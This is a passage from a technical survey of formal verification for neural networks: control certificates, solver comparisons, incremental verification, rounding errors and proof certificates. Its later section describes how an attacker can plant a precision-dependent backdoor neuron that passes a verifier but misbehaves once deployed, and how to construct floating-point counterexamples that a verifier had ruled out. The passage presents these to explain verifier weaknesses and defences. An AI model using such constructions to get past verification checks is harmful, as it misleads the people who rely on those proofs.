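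Suppose the halving system starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and states beyond 0.9 in either direction are unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 0.5 satisfies all three conditions. It is at most −0.25 on the initial set and at least 0.31 on the unsafe set. If x² is at most 0.5, the next value of x² is at most 0.125, so B is negative after the step. The states with B ≤ 0 serve the same purpose as the winning region in the water-tank game, but no one has to list them or divide them into finitely many cases. One query can again check all three conditions, since a counterexample only has to violate one of them.

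Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, join the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into a single computation graph, so that a network verifier can treat them as one large network and check the sign of its output. The certificate V appears twice in the graph, once for the current state and once for the next. Switching from a Lyapunov function to another kind of certificate usually means changing a few lines of code.

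### Learning the controller and its certificate together

Counterexample-guided synthesis searches for V by dividing the work between a learner and a solver. The learner proposes a controller and a certificate V, usually both neural networks. The solver looks for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the search ends.

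In the example, the learner might first propose u = −2.5x with V = x². The next state is −1.5x, and the solver could return the counterexample x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 2.25. Training on this state lowers the gain. Any gain between 0 and 2 passes the check.

Calling a complete solver in every round is slow. Wu and colleagues instead search for violations by following gradients and call a MILP solver only when that search stops helping. On an inverted pendulum, this took 8 seconds on average and always succeeded. When the MILP solver had to find every counterexample, runs took over 300 seconds and succeeded 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues use only gradient search during training and run the slow proof afterward.

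The guarantee comes from the final check, as it does with language models that write circuits. The loop may run forever even if a good controller exists.

### Which solver should do the checking?

Three kinds of solver can be used to verify neural networks that control physical systems. The SMT solver dReal handles nonlinear arithmetic, including sines and cosines, by splitting the region and bounding the formula on each piece. A MILP solver needs linear constraints, so someone has to enclose the equations of motion between linear functions, piece by piece. Bound propagation with input splitting also uses linear enclosures, but computes them automatically.

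Two studies together cover dReal, MILP and α,β-CROWN on the same four systems. Wu and colleagues ran their whole learning loop with dReal and with MILP. Yang and colleagues took networks trained by that method and compared MILP with α,β-CROWN on the final check only. One pair of columns therefore covers the whole learning loop, and the other covers only the final check.

| System | State variables | Whole loop, dReal | Whole loop, MILP | Final check, MILP | Final check, α,β-CROWN |
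|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 s | 8 s | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 421 s (60% success) | 10 s | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 2 h | 0.9 h | 448 s | 129 s |
| PVTOL (a drone in a vertical plane) | 6 | over 24 h | 13 h | 1,935 s | 217 s |

The choice of solver hardly matters for the pendulum, which has two state variables. Start-up accounts for most of α,β-CROWN's time there. On systems with four or six state variables, dReal never finished, and α,β-CROWN was 3.5 to 9 times faster than MILP.

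The PVTOL row measures only speed, because the original result didn't prove the intended property. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude a tiny box around the equilibrium, where every coordinate is below 0.1. Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded every state with any coordinate below 0.1, which in six dimensions leaves about 47% of the region unchecked. The solver's result was correct for the property as coded. After the code was fixed, training no longer succeeded.

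*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) provides a newer comparison that does not include MILP. Wei and colleagues wrote their own branch-and-bound verifier, which uses bounds on the certificate's curvature as well as its slope. The table gives the time to prove that V decreases despite bounded disturbances, for two-layer certificates.

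| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 s (half the runs timed out) | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 3.8 s | numerical failure | 1.9 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | numerical failure | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 h | numerical failure | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | 9.5 h |

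The failures of α,β-CROWN look like a software problem rather than a limit of bound propagation. On all these systems, the tool completed the simpler check that V is positive, and Yang and colleagues had used it to verify a six-variable quadrotor. Wei and colleagues also trained their networks to have limited slopes, which their own verifier takes advantage of.

dReal's results are harder to excuse. Even on the pendulum, its time to prove that V is positive rose from 0.06 seconds with two layers to 55 seconds with three, and with four it exceeded an hour. It remains a reasonable choice for a small certificate with two or three state variables, especially when the equations contain functions that other tools don't accept. MILP is still in use at this size too. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), published in November, relies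 on CPLEX for two systems with two variables each.

### Why state dimension limits the method

A certificate has to hold over the whole region, so the computation needed for input splitting rises steeply with the number of state variables. Cutting each axis into ten gives a million boxes in six dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Good bounds allow larger boxes where the certificate is easy to verify, but the growth is still steep. In the table above, the time for Wei and colleagues' verifier rose about 38-fold from four variables to six, and 68-fold from six to eight. These are different systems, so the ratios are only rough.

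In the worst case, checking a condition on n variables to within a tolerance δ requires a number of boxes proportional to (1/δ)^n if the verifier uses only a bound on the function's slope. For smooth functions, a bound on curvature reduces this to (1/δ)^(n/2). With eight variables, a tolerance ten times finer then multiplies the number of boxes by 10,000 instead of 100 million, but the growth is still exponential in the number of variables.

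Network size matters less at present because the networks are tiny. The quadrotor controller of Yang and colleagues has two hidden layers of eight neurons, and its certificate is a quadratic function, but verification still took 1.1 hours. A second quadrotor senses its surroundings only through six lidar rays and must estimate its state. The proof must also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the number of variables from four to eight, and verification took 8.9 hours.

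Better training has helped on small systems. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) splits the region during training and tightens the bounds on each piece. For the pendulum, this cut verification time from 33 seconds to 12 and more than doubled the certified area. Loading the pieces from training into the verifier cut the time to 1.8 seconds.

The competition benchmarks are at the same scale. Cersyve has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and its networks have roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each file contains the dynamics and the controller, so an ordinary network verifier can check that the certificate respects the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the certified set. LSNC (Lyapunov-stable neural control) contains stability queries like those Yang and colleagues studied.

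For a system with twelve state variables, a finite-horizon proof from a small initial set is currently more realistic than a certificate for the whole state space.

### The proof is only as good as the model

As with the water tank, both kinds of proof cover only the model, and changing only the controller's timing can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax models the same network as acting continuously and found a violation. Both results can be correct for their own models. Wu and colleagues verified versions of their systems that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, so their proofs don't cover the motion between steps.

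Sometimes the model of the physical system is itself learned. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which introduced the cersyve benchmark, describes fitting a neural network to a robot dog's motion for one of the tasks. A proof for this task applies to the fitted network, and it carries over to the robot only if someone can bound the fitting error.

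Wei and colleagues use such a bound by treating the difference between the model and reality as a disturbance and requiring V to fall for every disturbance up to the stated size. Uncertain parameters can enter the query as extra variables. In the halving example, suppose the actuator delivers b times the intended control, with b anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The next state is (1 − 0.5b)·x, which is at most 0.75 times as large as x, so V still falls by at least 44% per step. But the query now has two variables instead of one, and each further uncertain parameter adds another dimension to split.

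The error bound has to come from measurements or physical knowledge, since no solver can supply it. If the bound holds with only 99% confidence, the guarantee does too.

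## Reusing work when the question or the model changes

An audit of one network can involve thousands of related questions, and many owners retrain their networks often. How much earlier work a solver can reuse depends on what changed. A question becomes narrower when fewer inputs could be counterexamples, for example because the input region shrinks or the limit on the output rises. It becomes wider when more inputs could be counterexamples.

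| Change | Earlier proof | Earlier counterexample | Learned conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower question | still holds | may no longer count | still true |
| Wider question | may fail | still counts | may be false |
| New weights | may fail | may no longer count | may be false |

While searching the two-neuron network for an input with y > 2.5, the solver learned the clause "neuron 1 is active". The clause stays true if the question changes to y > 2.7 or if the input box shrinks. It is false for y > 1.9, because the input (0.98, −1) gives y = 1.98 with neuron 1 inactive (z1 = −0.02).

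Reusing false clauses can produce a false proof. The solver had ruled out neuron 1 being inactive, neuron 2 being inactive, and both being active, which together cover every case. If it reused these clauses for y > 1.9, it would immediately report a proof, even though (1, 0) is a counterexample.

New weights can invalidate the clause even when the question stays the same. If retraining changed z2 to 1.4·x1 − 1.4·x2, the input (0.98, −1) would give y ≈ 2.77 with neuron 1 still inactive.

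### Inheriting conflicts between questions

SAT solvers have long kept learned clauses from one query to the next, and general SMT solvers do the same when a user adds constraints. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* applies this idea to network verification by adding a store of conflicts to Marabou. The solver can reuse conflicts from an old query if the new query refines it, meaning that both concern the same network and the new query's input region and set of bad outputs lie inside the old ones.

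The SAT solver CaDiCaL stores the inherited conflicts as clauses. Whenever Marabou has bounded a case without settling it, CaDiCaL checks the neuron states fixed so far against these clauses. If the states contradict a clause, Marabou drops the case. If a clause forces the state of another neuron, Marabou adds that state to its constraints.

A property proved for the wider question also holds for every narrower one, so inherited conflicts help only when the wider search ended in a counterexample or a timeout. In a binary search for the largest radius at which a classifier is robust, each counterexample moves the search to a smaller radius, where the solver can reuse all the conflicts from the larger one.

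On 1,000 digit images, inheriting conflicts cut the average time for this search from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35× speedup. It also raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185.

The largest gain, a 1.92-fold speedup, came from checking Lyapunov certificates for a docking spacecraft with four state variables. When a query timed out, the verifier halved the input region and reused the query's conflicts when checking each half. Average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds over the 491 queries that needed splitting. Another 189 queries needed no splitting, so there were no earlier conflicts to reuse. The verifier also can't reuse conflicts from one training round in the next, because training changes the certificate's weights.

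In the third task, the verifier searched for a small set of pixels sufficient to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts to reuse, and for those images the average set shrank from 849 to 844 pixels.

### Restarting a MILP solver

A MILP solver can keep its search tree, its cuts and the bounds it computed in each case. The bounds remain valid after some changes because each one comes from a weighted sum of the constraints. For example, such a sum gives the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 for the two-neuron network. If the input range shrinks to x1 ≤ 0.8, this bound gives y ≤ 2.8 instead of y ≤ 3, and the solver doesn't have to solve another linear program. Changing the network's weights changes the constraints, so the old sum no longer proves the bound.

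Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested this kind of reuse, called a warm start, with the open-source solver SYMPHONY. Gurobi and CPLEX also support warm starts, but their makers don't publicly document what the solvers reuse, so a researcher couldn't tell what caused a speedup in either one.

The tests used three small digit classifiers and ten images, with a limit of one hour per problem. In each pair of problems, the solver reused its work on the first to start the second. Each range in the table covers the averages for the three networks.

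| What changed | Pairs | Average time from scratch | Average time with warm start | Pairs slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius (property holds at both) | 1,780 | 503–730 s | 16–83 s | 23 |
| Radius (property fails at both) | 120 | 142 s | 731 s | 116 |
| Image | 231 | 1,333–1,804 s | 65–295 s | 30 |
| Network | 133 | 978 s | 350 s | 43 |

These are by far the largest savings in this section, but they probably won't carry over to a good verifier. Bosman and colleagues stress that their baseline is not state of the art. SYMPHONY ran with default settings and without the tight neuron bounds that modern verifiers compute first, which left a lot of work for warm starts to save. The pairs also overlap heavily, since the 1,780 in the first row come from only 285 proved problems. It is also unclear how many of the timed-out problems warm starts solved, because the paper's conclusion gives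 300 out of 474 while its tables add up to 255.

In earlier work with a stronger solver, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tried Gurobi's warm starts on updated networks and found an insignificant speedup. One likely reason is that a commercial solver's warm start typically supplies a good starting solution. That helps to find an optimum, but most of the time in a proof goes into improving the bounds.

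Anyone who warm-starts a solver after changing the weights should check that it recomputes the old bounds and discards the old cuts. If it keeps them, it may return "proved" quickly but incorrectly.

### Carrying a search tree to new weights

A verifier can reuse the list of cases from an old proof after the network's weights change. Every input makes each neuron either active or inactive, so the leaves of the old branch-and-bound tree cover all inputs for any network with the same architecture. The verifier still has to bound each leaf with the new weights, but it can skip the search that produced the leaves.

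Suppose retraining changes z1 to 1.1·x1 + x2. The old tree for the two-neuron network has three leaves, and their new bounds on y are 2, 2.1 and 2.1. All are below 2.5, so three bound computations prove the property, whereas a search from scratch needs five. A tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, so if a fresh search would build the same tree, starting from the leaves saves just under half the bound computations.

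Improving the tree before reusing it can save more work. Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, removes splits that barely improved the bound the first time, such as a split on an irrelevant neuron, and favours splits that helped. In their worked example, a fresh search needs nine bound computations, reusing the tree needs five, and reusing the pruned tree needs three.

The table shows IVAN's speedups on five image classifiers. A value below 1 means that reuse made verification slower.

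| Change to the weights | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Rounded to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

On ACAS Xu, where the baseline splits input ranges, the speedup was 9.5 times for 16 bits and 3.1 times for 8 bits. The gains shrink as the weights change more, because the old splits no longer suit the new network. With 10% changes, four of the five classifiers took longer to verify with IVAN than from scratch. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change disturbs a network more than quantisation or fine-tuning usually does. If so, IVAN suits small updates, but the tests give little reason to use it after full retraining.

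When only the output layer changes, the largest change the old tree can tolerate is the proof's margin divided by the largest possible length of the vector of values entering that layer. In the two-neuron network, the margin is 0.5 and the largest length is 2, so the two output weights can move by a combined distance of 0.25. If one of them rises from 1 to 1.25, y can reach exactly 2.5 and the property still holds. The formula doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, which ordinary training also makes.

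IVAN's successor, Olive, first checks the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, report a clear advantage over IVAN when the updated network violates the property. When the property holds, Olive only matches IVAN, because a proof has to cover every case, whatever the order.

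### Proof templates

Abstract interpretation can reuse a proof about the later layers, even though it has no search tree to keep. It does this with a template, which is a box of neuron values at some layer for which the verifier has already proved the property. If the bounds for a new query at that layer fit inside the box, the verifier can stop there.

In the two-neuron network, one template is the box in which both ReLU outputs are at most 1.25, because y is then at most 2.5. Any input region that keeps z1 and z2 below 1.25 needs no further checking. If retraining raised both output weights to 1.1, the same box would allow y = 2.75, so the verifier would need a smaller template.

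The saving depends on where the template sits and how many queries fit. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, model the speedup. Without the cost of making and checking templates, their formula reduces to

1 / (1 − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer and ρ is the share of queries that fit. With seven layers and a template after the third, the speedup is 1.84 if 80% of queries fit and 1.21 if 30% do. Even if every query fits, it can't exceed 7/3.

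Often few queries fit in a template. A neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in any template that contains the query. If different queries make different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has so many unstable neurons that its bounds are too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore built FastCert, which first tries a small sample of queries and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. On properties that let an attacker change a few pixels arbitrarily, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

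### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification analyzes the old and new networks together and bounds how far their outputs can differ. If the old network satisfies its property by a margin larger than this bound, the new network satisfies it too.

In the earlier example, z1 changes from x1 + x2 to 1.1·x1 + x2. The difference is 0.1·x1, which is at most 0.1, and a ReLU never increases a difference. So y rises by at most 0.1, from a maximum of 2 to at most 2.1, and the property holds without any case splits. We need the old maximum to show this, because the verdict "y ≤ 2.5" alone would only imply that the new y is at most 2.6. The margin that a MILP solver or bounding method reports is therefore worth storing.

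VeryDiff, the tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), computes this bound with a differential zonotope. As Athavale and colleagues explain, each layer before its ReLU turns the incoming difference Δ into

W1·Δ + (W1 − W2)·x + (b1 − b2)

where W1 and W2 are the two networks' weights, b1 and b2 are their biases, and x is the second network's input to the layer. The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the new difference that this layer creates.

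If only a few weights change, most of these additions are zero, but ordinary training usually changes weights in every layer, so every layer contributes. A neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 can shift by as much as 1 if each of its weights moves by 0.001, and later layers may amplify the shift. The method suits quantised or lightly edited networks. It can also show that an update has preserved the old behaviour when there is no full specification.

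### Reusing a BDD

Once a BDD represents a system, it can be reused to answer many questions about that system. Verifying a new property of a binarised network often takes only one more "and" operation and a check for remaining counterexamples. Changing the weights changes the function, so the program has to rebuild at least the affected parts of the BDD.

In synthesis, a stricter specification can only shrink the winning region. If level 3 becomes unsafe in the water tank, the solver can start from the six old winning states instead of all eight. It drops (3, off) because that state is now unsafe and (2, on) because a demand of 0 would take the level to 3. The other four states remain winning.

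A looser specification leaves the old controller correct, but the controller may miss newly allowed options. To find them, the solver has to reconsider states it previously removed. If the model of the tank changes, neither shortcut is safe in general.

### Dividing the proof into parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into parts and verifies each one separately. If the first part always produces values in some set I, and the second part meets the property for every input in I, then the whole system meets the property.

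*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule inside a single network. Its tool, CoVeNN, cuts the network into pieces that fit in memory and uses a box as the set I at each cut. It starts with a loose box, estimates a tighter one from sampled outputs of the piece, and checks the estimate with an ordinary verifier. If the estimate is too tight, CoVeNN widens it to the bounds that the verifier proved.

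Duong and colleagues tested 140 robustness properties on networks with up to 110 layers, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of the properties with NeuralSAT as its verifier and 59 with α,β-CROWN. Part of that difference comes from a layer type that α,β-CROWN handles less well. Run alone, NeuralSAT proved only 14 and α,β-CROWN only 11, mainly because they ran out of memory. When CoVeNN can't prove a property, it answers "unknown" and can't report a counterexample.

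The boxes also lose information. In the two-neuron network, each ReLU output ranges from 0 to 2, so no valid box after the hidden layer can be tighter. That box allows y = 4, so CoVeNN could never prove y ≤ 2.5 by cutting the network there.

CoVeNN is designed to save memory, and its tests don't cover updated networks. In principle, if an update changes only the last piece of the network, the guarantees for the earlier pieces still hold. After full retraining, every piece needs a new check, although the old boxes could serve as first guesses.

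Dividing the proof between the network and the system around it is more useful for models that change often. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes this approach with Vehicle, a language for specifying what the network must do. A network verifier such as Marabou checks that the network meets the specification. A separate proof, written and machine-checked in a proof assistant, shows that any network that meets the specification makes the system safe.

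For example, a control loop might add u to the state x at each step. If x isn't 0 and u lies strictly between 0 and −2x, the next state is closer to 0 than x was. This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so after any retraining, only the claim that the network keeps u in this range needs a new proof.

### What the savings are worth

In the worst case, where each unstable neuron doubles the work, a speedup of 1.92 offsets less than one additional neuron, and IVAN's best speedup on the image classifiers, 4.43, offsets about two. Speedups of this size don't change which networks a complete verifier can handle, though they can let a query finish that would otherwise have narrowly timed out. CoVeNN does handle larger networks, because it removes a memory bottleneck, but only for properties that can still be proved with the loose boxes.

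Better bounds often save more work than reuse does, and they also help with the first query. *Clip-and-Verify* cut the number of cases by as much as 96% on some benchmarks without using any earlier run. The two savings may not multiply, because a verifier that needs fewer cases leaves less work to reuse. The gains reported so far for IVAN and the inherited conflicts are on verifiers slower than α,β-CROWN.

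For an audit of a fixed network, it makes sense to try the broadest useful question first, because a proof settles all the narrower ones and a failed attempt may leave conflicts that speed up later attempts at them. For a model that changes every week, old counterexamples are the most useful thing to keep, since they take milliseconds to rerun and may reveal a violation before any solver starts. If none of them reveals a violation and training has changed all the weights, the owner should plan for a full verification run.

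## Checking that a "verified" answer is true

A verdict of "proved" can be wrong about a deployed network because of rounding or a bug in the verifier. A buyer can't detect either problem from the verdict alone and needs other checks.

### Rounding errors that refute a proof

Recall that with 32-bit numbers, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1.

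Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit such errors systematically against network verifiers. They trained robust classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and used MIPVerify to prove local robustness. They then searched for images that only just pass:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify's answer is about to change. The network is provably robust at one brightness but not at another that differs by less than one ten-millionth.
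2. Find the allowed change to this image that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, until rounding errors tip the network into the wrong class.

Jia and Rinard constructed misclassified images that MIPVerify had ruled out. They did this for five implementations of the same convolution, two on CPUs and three on GPUs, and had to search separately for each because each rounds differently. Some of the error may also come from the verifier, since its MILP solver, Gurobi, uses 64-bit floating point.

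These images are extreme by design, and a random image is very unlikely to lie so close to the boundary. But Jia and Rinard also proved that borderline images exist for practically any classifier, so an attacker who controls the inputs can look for them.

### Networks that behave differently on another machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker who chooses the weights can do much more damage, making the deployed network differ arbitrarily from the one in the proof.

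For example, suppose an attacker adds a hidden neuron d to the two-neuron network. The neuron sums three constants, 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and the attacker adds 10·(1 − d) to the output y. In real arithmetic d is 1, so the extra term is 0 and the proof of y ≤ 2.5 still holds. A 32-bit program that sums the constants from left to right gets d = 0, so y rises by 10 for every input. A 64-bit program gets d = 1, and so can a 32-bit program that sums them in a different order, so tests on those programs would miss the backdoor.

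Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including those that account for their own rounding errors.

Such care isn't enough. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic and rounds outward (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). With 32-bit numbers and the left-to-right order, it encloses 16,777,216 + 1 between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so d lies between 0 and 2. This range includes the deployed value, and the verifier correctly fails to prove the property. With 64-bit numbers, or with a different order, it computes d as exactly 1 and reports a proof that is correct for the real-number network but wrong for the deployed one.

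Checking every order of addition is impractical. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs, but 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and a neuron may have thousands of inputs. Parallel hardware can also change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the deployed output as a set of possible results and require the property to hold for all of them. They know of no verifier that is sound in this sense when the order can vary.

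The order of operations can matter even without a backdoor. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced misclassifications just by changing that order.

### Allowing for rounding

Outward rounding is worth having because it protects a proof from the verifier's own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description, as reported by Ladner and colleagues, limits the promise to CPUs. PyRAT competed on a GPU machine that year, so the guarantee may not cover its competition results.

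To cover the deployed program as well, a verifier could widen each neuron's bounds by the largest possible rounding error. For 32-bit numbers, the error in a sum of n terms is at most about

(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (the sum of the terms' absolute values)

whatever the order. For a neuron with 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.006. For the backdoor neuron it is about 4, which is wide enough to include the deployed value, so the verifier would not report a proof. The cost is looser bounds in every layer. The formula also assumes ordinary addition. Jia and Rinard point out that faster convolution methods, such as Winograd's, can have larger errors and need their own analysis.

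A simpler option is to prove a bound on the final output with a safety margin, such as y ≤ 2.4 when the requirement is y ≤ 2.5. This would exclude the borderline images that Jia and Rinard found, as long as the margin exceeds the rounding error of the whole network. A margin doesn't stop a malicious supplier, who can replace the factor of 10 in the backdoor with any other number. It is reasonable for a network trained in-house, but a network from an untrusted source needs an analysis of each neuron's rounding error.

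The owner can also make the deployed program more predictable by fixing the processor, the software library and the order of operations. Interval arithmetic that follows the same steps at the same precision then bounds the deployed output. Both papers also suggest quantised or fixed-point networks, whose whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order unless a total overflows. Software-level verifiers, which check the program itself, remain an option for small components.

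### Deciding whether a counterexample is real

Rounding also makes counterexamples ambiguous. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). One accepted only exact violations, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth (Kaulen et al.).

With the tolerance, SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20, and NNV's from 0 to 19. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule. Only fifth and sixth place swapped in the ranking.

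The counts rose because accepting more counterexamples makes more proofs look wrong. Some of those proofs may be correct, because a tolerance can admit inputs that don't violate the property. In the two-neuron network, for example, y never exceeds 2, so a proof that y ≤ 2 is correct. But the input (1, 0) gives y = 2 exactly, so a rule that accepts violations to within one millionth would count it as a counterexample and penalise the proof.

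Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

| Output of the submitted counterexample | Points for the tool | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | yes |
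| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| Misses by more | −150 | no |

Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline question and both earn points. This is fair to the tools, but it leaves the user without an answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing which software is used makes the result reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. A user needs a result that holds for the deployed implementation.

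### Counting wrong answers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The 2026 competition report counts "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Faults | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

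The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no faults.

This count mixes two problems of very different severity. A false proof could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. A "violated" answer without a valid counterexample is much less dangerous, because anyone who reruns the input will notice the error.

The total can be misleading, as it is for Agate, a new tool that its developer calls a work in progress. A last-minute bug corrupted Agate's counterexamples, so it received no credit for any violation. This bug probably caused most of its faults. On the sentence classifiers, Agate had 661 faults, and 662 of the properties there are violated. But the bug may not explain every fault, because the benchmark results imply that Agate reported violations of at least 14 properties that α,β-CROWN had proved.

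NeuralSAT's faults are harder to interpret. It had 86 on the sentence classifiers and 8 on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. At least 58 of the 86 concern properties that are violated, so they could be either false proofs or correct verdicts with defective counterexamples. Users should check the individual answers in the published result files before relying on a proof from this version.

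Seven of ACT's ten faults come from a benchmark on distribution shift. ACT received credit there for all 64 true properties but for only one of the eight violated ones, and the other seven are the faults. If ACT reported those seven as proved, it claimed a proof for almost every property in that benchmark, and its 200 proofs for vision transformers would deserve even more suspicion.

The organisers depend on other tools to refute a false proof, so a record with no faults is weaker evidence than it seems. SobolBox, for example, had only two recorded faults even though its "proofs" are based on sampling.

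### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks make false proofs easier to expose. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Half are satisfiable, and Manino knows in advance which ones.

SoundnessBench, by the α,β-CROWN team, includes some properties with built-in counterexamples that are hard to find by following gradients. If a verifier's attack misses the counterexample and its bounds have a bug, it may report a proof of a false property. On the 60 instances in the 2026 version, SuperSimple's gradient attack found no violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

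SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench together make up less than 5% of the instances in the regular track, but they account for a large share of the faults in tools other than Agate, NeuralSAT and nnenum. All 14 of SuperSimple's faults and CORA's only fault came from SAT ReLU, and α,β-CROWN's only fault came from SoundnessBench. Although the correct answers for these benchmarks are known, the organisers still rely on the tools' counterexamples. They plan to explore using the known answers directly.

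Users can also test a verifier's bounds on their own network by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values lie within the bounds. ACT has a built-in version of this check. For example, if a bug gave z1 in the two-neuron network an upper bound of 0.5, the input (1, 0) would expose it by giving z1 = 1. The check takes little computing time and can be repeated at every layer, but it catches a wrong bound only when a sampled value falls outside it, so it can miss small errors.

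### Proof certificates

For linear constraints, a proof certificate can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

Suppose the two-neuron network had an input for which y ≥ 2.5 and neuron 1 is off. Let r1 and r2 be the neurons' outputs. The table lists the constraints that would have to hold, with a multiplier for each.

| Constraint | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
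| −r1 − r2 ≤ −2.5 | y is at least 2.5 | 1 |
| r1 ≤ 0 | neuron 1 is off | 1 |
| r2 − ½·x1 + ½·x2 ≤ 1 | upper line for neuron 2 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | input range | ½ |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | input range | ½ |

If we multiply each constraint by its number and add the results, all the variables on the left cancel, and the right-hand sides sum to −2.5 + 0 + 1 + ½ + ½ = −0.5. This gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no such input exists.

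Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints like this has no solution. The checker has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand side is below zero (Gokavarapu, 2025, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*). It uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

A complete proof also needs separate multipliers for the case with both neurons on and the case with only neuron 1 on, and the checker has to confirm that the three cases cover every possibility. The upper line for neuron 2 depends on the bounds −2 ≤ z2 ≤ 2, so these need proofs too. For example, adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 gives z2 ≤ 2.

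Learned conflicts can also have certificates. The only neuron state in the table is "neuron 1 is off", so the same multipliers prove the learned clause "neuron 1 is active". Gokavarapu uses such certificates to let a verifier reuse conflicts without making the final proof harder to check.

The solver can still search in fast floating-point arithmetic. If its multipliers are slightly off, a small term such as 0.0001·x1 may remain on the left. Adding 0.0001 times the constraint −x1 ≤ 1 cancels this term and raises the right-hand side by 0.0001. The contradiction has a margin of 0.5, so it still holds. If a property holds with almost no margin, its proof may fail after this repair.

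### The size and limits of a certificate

The size of a certificate depends mostly on the number of cases. The ACAS Xu property that took Reluplex 50 hours needed about 550,000 splits, which would leave about as many cases to document. With one 8-byte multiplier for each of roughly 1,000 constraints per case, the certificate would take about 4.4 gigabytes, though many multipliers are usually zero and need no storage.

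The network has 13,000 weights, so checking it would take about 7 billion multiplications, or about 12 minutes at 10 million exact multiplications per second. These are rough estimates, and fractions with many digits would slow the checker down. But the checker doesn't have to search, and it can check the cases in parallel.

Writing the certificate also restricts the solver, which is partly why PICID proved fewer ACAS Xu properties than NeuralSAT in the comparison described earlier.

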